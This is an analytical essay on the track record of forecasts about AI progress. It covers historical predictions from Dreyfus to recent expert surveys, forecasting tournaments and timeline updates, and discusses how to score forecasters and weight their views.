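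Hubert Dreyfus made the same mistake in his 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI*. Armstrong and colleagues find much of the paper "astoundingly prescient". Dreyfus saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. But he also wrote that "the boundary may be near", and he didn't foresee that researchers would develop new methods for the problems on his list. He was a better guide than the optimists for the following decades because no method could yet supply many parts at once.

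Listing the missing parts also worked well as an argument against brain simulation, because Markram's project did have to find and enter the biological details piece by piece. Kogge's group likewise listed the obstacles between the machines of 2008 and an exaflop. These obstacles were separate, since more efficient arithmetic did not reduce the energy needed to move numbers between chips. A list of missing parts is therefore good evidence of a long wait when someone has to supply each part, but much weaker evidence when a machine might learn several of them from the same data.

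### Three ways to argue from the brain

Brain simulation went wrong because its builders still had to know which biological details matter. The weakness of Moravec's comparison of computing power is its assumption that a fast enough computer will also have the right program. His failed forecast about household robots is evidence against that assumption.

Comparisons with the brain's structure did best, since DiCarlo and colleagues got the general form of object recognition right. But even though the brain proves that a design can work, researchers can't infer from it how soon engineers will find a way to train a copy.

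We now know which features of the brain were worth copying, but in 2009 spikes, dendrites, the whole wiring pattern of the cortex, and pooling each had supporters. Anyone who counts only the convolutional network as "inspired by the brain" will overrate arguments based on the brain.

### From faster chips to more capable machines

Predictions about chips were good, and their errors were small when measured in years. Dally overestimated the speed of Nvidia's chips about threefold, which is less than three years of growth if speeds rise by 50% a year, as Huang assumed. Estimates of the brain's computing power span a 10,000-fold range, which is 23 years of growth at the same rate. So when a forecaster derives a date for AI from hardware, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the amount of computing required.

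Forecasts about computing also did better than others in an older set. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) had a panel of technologists rate them. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of eight other fields, such as aerospace and materials. Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing more predictable. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain the difference from their data.

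These results are weak evidence about predicting AI. Two of the four best-rated items on the 1967 list were cheap worldwide communication and the "pervasive business use of computers". Cheaper hardware leads fairly directly to both, but not to a machine that understands language.

Hsu's forecast for Go is the main success in using hardware extrapolation to date an AI milestone. The forecast may have worked as a loose upper limit on the date, which is how defenders of Cotra's report interpret her estimate. But nobody built the machine he described, so it is unknown whether it would have played as well as he expected.

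### Historical cycles

Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a pattern that has no known cause by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. Moore's law passes, since it survived several changes of technology and it is hard to think of a small event that would have stopped it. Hanson once used a series of past economic revolutions to predict the date of the next one. That pattern does badly on the test, because a different climate or a shortage of coal could easily have shifted the start of farming or industry by centuries.

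Church's pendulum fails this test too. He attributed the swing of the 1990s to a collapse in research funding. If funding had collapsed ten years later, the twenty-year cycle would have been a thirty-year one. The pendulum also has only two positions. Neural networks, which had been out of favour, returned in the 2010s, but they learn from data and so belong on the side that Church expected to lose ground.

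Dreyfus reasoned from a cycle more successfully in 1965. He noticed that AI projects tended to start with quick successes, followed by grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. A plausible cause is that researchers solve the easy cases first. Hanson applied similar reasoning to the boom of the 2010s. A forecaster who says that every boom will fade can be right many times in a row, but can't use that rule to recognise the exception.

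### Confidence in the current method

Several forecasters extrapolated from the method of the day instead of from the field's performance. Schaeffer and colleagues expected Go programs to improve through better simulated games. The speech researchers of 2009 expected hidden Markov models and n-grams to last more than twenty years. Individual methods tend to level off, but the field can keep improving because researchers switch methods.

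Over one year, it is usually safe to expect more of the same method. The mistake is to carry this confidence over to ten or twenty years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the formula for risks that build up:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Suppose a field has a 7% chance each year of replacing its main method. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one replacement is 52% within ten years and 77% within twenty. Experiments have repeatedly found that people underestimate how quickly such risks add up.

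Researchers who were confident in a method they had just adopted predicted well. The Berkeley researchers of 2014 were right that convolutional features would spread, and Bengio was right in 2013 that much larger networks would do better. Improvement with size was a useful but not decisive sign that a method would succeed. The method these researchers used was arguably still improving with size while the old ones had stopped, but the features that Coates learned from image patches in 2011 were also improving with size, and they did not take over.

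### Were most forecasts too pessimistic?

Eight forecasts in the table give a date by which AI would have some technical ability, not counting human-level AI and brain simulation. Hsu's deadline was met. Four forecasts were too late, by 8 to 26 years. Three were too early. Yamashita's was off by one year and Efros's by four, and the third was Moravec's forecast of household robots. Two of the four late forecasts come from the same survey, so the pessimism shows more in the size of the errors than in their number, although Karpathy's undated ceiling for CIFAR-10 accuracy was also too low.

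Outside narrow abilities, the wrong predictions were mostly too optimistic. Markram and Modha expected brain simulation and the machines for it too soon. Huang was slightly too optimistic about chips, and the speech researchers of 1997 were far too optimistic about how people would book flights.

Studies of other technologies don't show a general bias towards pessimism either. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts the common view that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but lists computers and wireless telephones among the exceptions.

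The form of a prediction also limits the direction in which it can be wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, since they apparently expected 90–95% of their 100 innovations to happen and only about 45% did, though the book's wording leaves some doubt about what they expected. But a list of things that will exist by 2000 can only be too optimistic, because nobody counts the inventions it left out as errors, while a claim that programs will level off at 90% can only be too pessimistic. The mix of these two kinds of prediction in a collection therefore affects whether a field looks naive or gloomy.

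### Specialists and outsiders

We can't tell whether specialists predicted worse than outsiders, because nobody put the same questions to a group of ordinary people at the time. Coulom and Levy were specialists in game programs, and Coulom was wrong by 8 years and Levy by 19. Yamashita and Hsu were specialists too, and did well. Kurzweil came closer than the speech researchers on translating telephones and did worse on adoption, but he had worked on voice recognition, so he was not really an outsider.

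In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier work on politics, forecasters asked about the next few years were hardly more accurate inside their own speciality than outside it. They also had trouble beating a simple extrapolation from how often such events usually happen. Tetlock and colleagues reject the popular claim that this work showed experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

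In a later study, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change. The results are reported as AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' lead was larger at 25 years than at five. The questions may have been fairly easy, because some countries, such as Pakistan, were clearly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than others, such as Ireland. Tetlock and colleagues also warn that the samples were small and the schedule was rushed.

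One explanation that fits both politics and AI is that experts judge well when the task repeats, feedback is available, and the problem breaks down into parts. These conditions come from a list that Armstrong and colleagues reproduce. Chip designers work under them, since they have a new generation of chips every few years and numbers to check their predictions against, but someone predicting when a machine will first understand a joke does not.

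Credentials are a poor guide to who will forecast well. The mathematicians and engineers who planned the first AI conference in 1955 had built working computers and programs, and they thought ten people could make significant progress on language or abstraction in one summer. Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, predicted the following years better. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a sensible reader at the time would have trusted the conference's planners over Dreyfus.

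### The right date for the wrong reason

Hsu correctly predicted the period in which computers would master Go but was wrong about what kind of machine would do it. Horst Simon won his bet that no computer would reach an exaflop by 2019, but he wrongly believed that power efficiency had almost reached its limit. Efros, Halevy and colleagues, and Bengio, by contrast, saw roughly where the field was going but gave the wrong date or none.

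None of the AI forecasts in the table combined an accurate date with the right method. This fits the difference that Fye and colleagues found between predicting if something will happen and predicting when. Someone who understands a method can often see what it might do, but the date also depends on budgets, competitors and ideas that other people haven't had yet. A trend reflects the past effects of all these factors but doesn't explain them.

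### One surprise behind many errors

A failure to expect deep learning explains at least part of the error in ten rows of the table, from Levy's date to the Winograd test. Ten errors with a common cause are much weaker evidence than ten separate ones. If n errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as this number of independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

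With n = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 1.8, and adding more forecasts of the same kind could not raise it above 2. The real correlation is unknown, but a value around one half is plausible for predictions about the same decade that missed the same invention.

Tetlock and colleagues test how much their results depend on chance by rescoring the forecasts against events that nearly happened. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The same test can be applied to predictions about Go by supposing that no large company had taken an interest in the game and that a program had first beaten a top player in 2024.

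| Forecaster | Actual result (2016) | If it had happened in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Deadline met | Deadline missed |
| Yamashita | −1 | −9 |
| Coulom | +8 | 0 |
| Levy | +19 | +11 |

Coulom's guess would then look like an experienced programmer's caution, and Yamashita's trend line like naive optimism. Trend extrapolation looks good in the AI cases mostly because of this one game.

Scoring adds more uncertainty because assessors disagree. When nine volunteers assessed Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", according to Armstrong and colleagues. Kurzweil's own review counted 102 of 108 as correct. Differences in difficulty are even harder to allow for. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time, and Robert Heinlein about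 35% of the time, on predictions mostly more than thirty years ahead. That is close to Kahn and Wiener's 45%, but nobody knows whether the two sets were equally hard. Karnofsky, who argues that long-range forecasts about AI deserve attention, calls the writers' record "fine" but concedes that there is no clear benchmark.

Larger samples reduce some of these problems but not the common cause. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* includes a warning from one of the energy study's researchers that the study covered a single period and "correlated energy technologies". Such studies also can't easily separate a method from the people who use it, since a forecaster who collects data may be more careful in other ways. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) says the ideal would be a series of experiments that test different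 methods on many long-range questions. Each experiment would take at least ten years to produce a result.

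## How much weight to give experts now

If forecasters have improved since 2014, earlier errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of today's forecasts. Later forecasters had two advantages: they knew that deep learning worked, and many gave probabilities, which others could score.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The survey ran in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. The sample was better than those of the 2009 to 2013 surveys because people were chosen for their published work rather than their interest in human-level AI. Those who didn't reply were also similar in seniority and citation counts to those who did.

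The combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. Respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing Python code.

In February 2023 Levermore (2023) checked how many of the 32 milestones had happened. He took the respondents' median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, and used the highest probability whose date had passed. For example, respondents gave AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so after five and a half years he counted this as a 10% forecast. He judged that 10 milestones had happened; the respondents had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore first calculated 0.19, but readers persuaded him to change his verdicts on two tasks, winning at StarCraft and explaining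 a game-playing program's moves.

This score is less impressive than it looks, though Levermore called it "fairly good". A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI achieved, would have scored 0.215. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but the comparison suggests the experts were much better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones.

He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, which worsened the score to 0.31. He took this to suggest that the experts had some idea which areas would advance fastest. His single shuffle exaggerates the difference, because the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The remaining gap is only modest evidence of skill because there were just 32 tasks.

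About 70% of the experts' total penalty came from six tasks that counted as 10% forecasts but happened. Four of the six involved producing text or code. The experts had thought folding laundry and winning at the game Angry Birds were more likely, but neither had happened. So the rise of language models affected this score in much the same way as deep learning affected the earlier ones.

Levermore cautioned that laboratories may have reached some milestones in private and that his verdicts were partly subjective, so he was 90% confident only that between 7 and 15 milestones had been reached. He also worried that rounding was unfair to the experts, but it made little difference, since drawing straight lines between their three dates instead gives 0.22. His last caveat, that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty, is more serious.

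The 2016 respondents gave even odds that machines would find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 50 years, or by 2066. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and hundreds of other open problems by October. If these results count, the forecast was 40 years too late, a larger error than any in the speech surveys. They may not count, because the milestone also required machines to think of the theorems themselves.

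### Trends and hunches

Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored the predictions he had made a year earlier and got 0.22. His calculation includes a forecast he had said he would leave out because it depended on another that had failed. Without it, his score is 0.21.

Three of Brundage's forecasts extended a trend in how well programs played Atari video games. All three came true, with an average score of 0.12. His other eight forecasts averaged 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. But two of the three Atari forecasts were about the same number, the best median Atari score as a percentage of a human tester's, which turned out to be 434%. He gave an 80% chance that it would be between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%.

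That result also required far more computing power than earlier programs had used. The best program with resources comparable to theirs reached only 223%. As with AlphaGo, the trend continued partly because a company was willing to spend more.

All of Brundage's errors were overestimates. In two cases, one of them speech recognition, he had deferred to a few experts who expected fast progress. He also noticed that he had treated a research area's popularity as a sign that it would soon succeed, although people often work on a problem because it is hard.

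On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, predictions on yes-or-no AI questions scored 0.207, according to Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who worked there. The three scores are nearly identical, but the forecasters answered different questions over different periods, so the scores don't show that they were equally good.

### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that put the same questions to specialists and to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened in AI.

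| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

AI specialists and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The specialists' better result may partly reflect a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field, rather than a better understanding of the technology. Climate specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but in their field this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted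 $4.50 and the climate specialists $3.50.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat either a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

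### Thirteen years in one

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task had moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the following year, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved to 2047.

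Forecasts for narrower tasks hardly changed. On average, respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do the same 32 tasks one year earlier than respondents in 2022 had, though they gave later dates for 11 of them. This makes it doubtful that the 13-year shift came from a careful reassessment of what machines still had to learn.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% gave one 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability by certain years implied 34 years. The forecast date was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation. These two events are nearly the same, and Grace and her co-authors couldn't explain the gap.

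Even after the shift, respondents' forecasts for mathematics were far too late. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. Todd reports that the next survey, in December 2024, gave a median of about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, so the later forecast was about 28 years too late, slightly further off than the earlier one. Speech researchers had made the same kind of change between 1997 and 2009.

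Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, also scored his own forecasts. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters did better on the wider economy, correctly expecting no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

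Todd has an interest in showing that people underestimate AI, though he reports his own misses. His examples probably also share a cause. He says progress had sped up in 2024 and he hadn't known whether to expect this to last.

### The current spread of views

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys specialists and superforecasters, includes many experts who expect slower progress. Its survey of April and May 2026 defined human-level AI as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the work in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. If 2050 is treated as the date with even odds in that case, the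 overall chance by then is only about 40%.

The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need, and the expert median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. This is a good reason to doubt the panel's short-term forecasts of software ability, but it is weaker evidence against the 2050 forecast, which also depends on every other kind of desk work.

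The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the fast end of the range of forecasts. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicting that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

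They reached these dates by extending several recent trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out. The simple extrapolations all gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they draw on much the same evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. METR's estimate was also rough, since its researchers would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one the project now infers.

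In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He agrees that dates should move earlier, but worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers, likely in 2027 | Recent trends, AI speeding up its own development |
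| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | The same, a little under 50% in 2027 | Judgement of other people's evidence |
| Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level AI in two to three years | None reported |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | Human-level AI about 2047, if before 2100 | Combined individual judgements |
| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | Human-level AI about 2050, if before 2100 | Combined individual judgements |

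Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since an AI that can do AI research might still be unable to do a lawyer's job. Another part arises because the panel answered six months before METR's report. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that substantial disagreement remains even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

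### Weighting a forecaster's record

There is a standard way to turn past forecasts into weights. When an event happens, multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave it:

new ratio of weights = old ratio × (B's probability / A's probability)

Suppose expert A gave an event a 10% chance, expert B gave it 50%, and it happened. A reader who had trusted them equally should now give B five times as much weight as A, or 83% against 17%. A reader who had trusted A ten times as much as B should still trust A twice as much. If the event had not happened, A would have gained weight relative to B, but only by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

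With ten such questions, B's advantage would be 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. This is correct only if each question tests something new. Suppose all ten events would happen if deep learning succeeded, and none would happen otherwise. Then A's 10% and B's 50% are just forecasts of whether deep learning would succeed. The answer to the first question determines the other nine, so B's advantage is still only five.

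For the tournament's four AI questions, multiplying the ratios in its table favors the specialists by a factor of about 65. All four questions concerned the abilities of language models, so a single surprise could explain most of the result. If one surprise explains all of it, a reasonable figure is the typical ratio for one question, about 2.8. If the correlation between questions is instead one half, the four count as about 1.6 independent questions, and the factor is about 5.

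The discount can change a conclusion considerably. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%. With equal weights, the average is 35%. It rises to 48% if the first forecaster gets three times the weight of the second, and to 59% with 65 times the weight.

Even the smaller advantage may not carry over from predicting test scores to predicting human-level AI. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so giving more weight to people with better short-term records wouldn't have changed the group's long-term views much. It's too early to tell whether short-term accuracy helps with long-range questions, because none of those has an answer yet.

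### What should a reader discount?

There is a fairly good case for discounting experts' pessimism about technical ability. Specialists expected advances in speech, language and Go many years later than they happened, and in 2024 researchers' forecast for mathematics was still 28 years too late, after a decade of evidence that deep learning could surprise them. But pessimism is a poor description of experts in general, since the 2016 survey was about right on the number of milestones and Brundage's errors were all too optimistic.

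It is more sensible to treat experts' long-range dates as wide ranges than to discount them entirely. The dates can't be precise measurements, since rewording the question can double the time until the predicted event, and the predicted date can move by 13 years in a single year. But people who plan for the future have to assume some date, and if they ignore the experts, they are left with their own guess, which is probably worse. A median of 2047 from a survey like this is compatible with 2030 and with 2080.

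Extrapolating measured trends has the best record for predicting dates, both in Go and in Brundage's forecasts, but a forecaster still has to decide which period's trend to extend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of software task AI can handle had historically doubled every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. Going from 3.1-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires nearly six doublings, which would be complete in the second half of 2029 at the slower rate and in mid-2028 at the faster one.

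Forecasting from the trend also requires an endpoint. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what task length would mean that AI could take over a company's programming, or whether any length would.

Experts can be worth listening to about AI even when they predict dates poorly. They know what current systems can do and which methods are improving, but there is little reason to think they know when future advances will arrive.

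Church and the designers of the Winograd test knew the state of the art but still misjudged which method would come next. The state of the art is also harder to know now than it was in 2012, when researchers published most of their best systems. As Levermore noted, companies may now reach milestones without disclosing them. Their employees know more than outsiders but also have more reason to promote the technology.

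### Could the correction go too far?

Someone who knows how late past forecasts were may want to move every expert's date earlier, but the size of the correction depends almost entirely on which past forecast they use. The 2016 respondents expected machines to prove important theorems in 50 years, and it took about 10, so they overestimated the wait fivefold. The 2023 survey put machines that outperform people at every task 24 years away, in 2047. Dividing that wait by five moves the date to 2028. People are more likely to remember the theorem forecast, but the same 2016 respondents expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by early 2023 and 10 were reached, which suggests leaving the 2047 date almost unchanged.

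Forecasters have also already corrected themselves. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Moving the 2033 date earlier because of errors made before 2022 would probably count the same evidence twice.

People who expected very fast progress have overshot, too. In 2025 members of the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five well-known predictions it could settle, and the failures include Hinton's forecast that AI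 would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate can't represent forecasters in general. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a broader check of 64 Metaculus questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI progress too soon.

These cases don't cancel out the recent forecasts that were too slow. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast, but progress at 75% of its pace was still faster than most forecasters expected. The evidence reasonably supports moving a typical expert forecast somewhat earlier for test scores over the next year or two. The evidence for doing the same with human-level AI is much weaker, because no forecast of its arrival has yet been confirmed.

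Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for several possible dates and decide in advance what evidence would make them change course, such as AI that can complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. This approach relies less on any one forecast, but governments would have to prepare before the evidence arrives. If those who expect human-level AI within one to four years are right, there may be little time to act after the evidence arrives.
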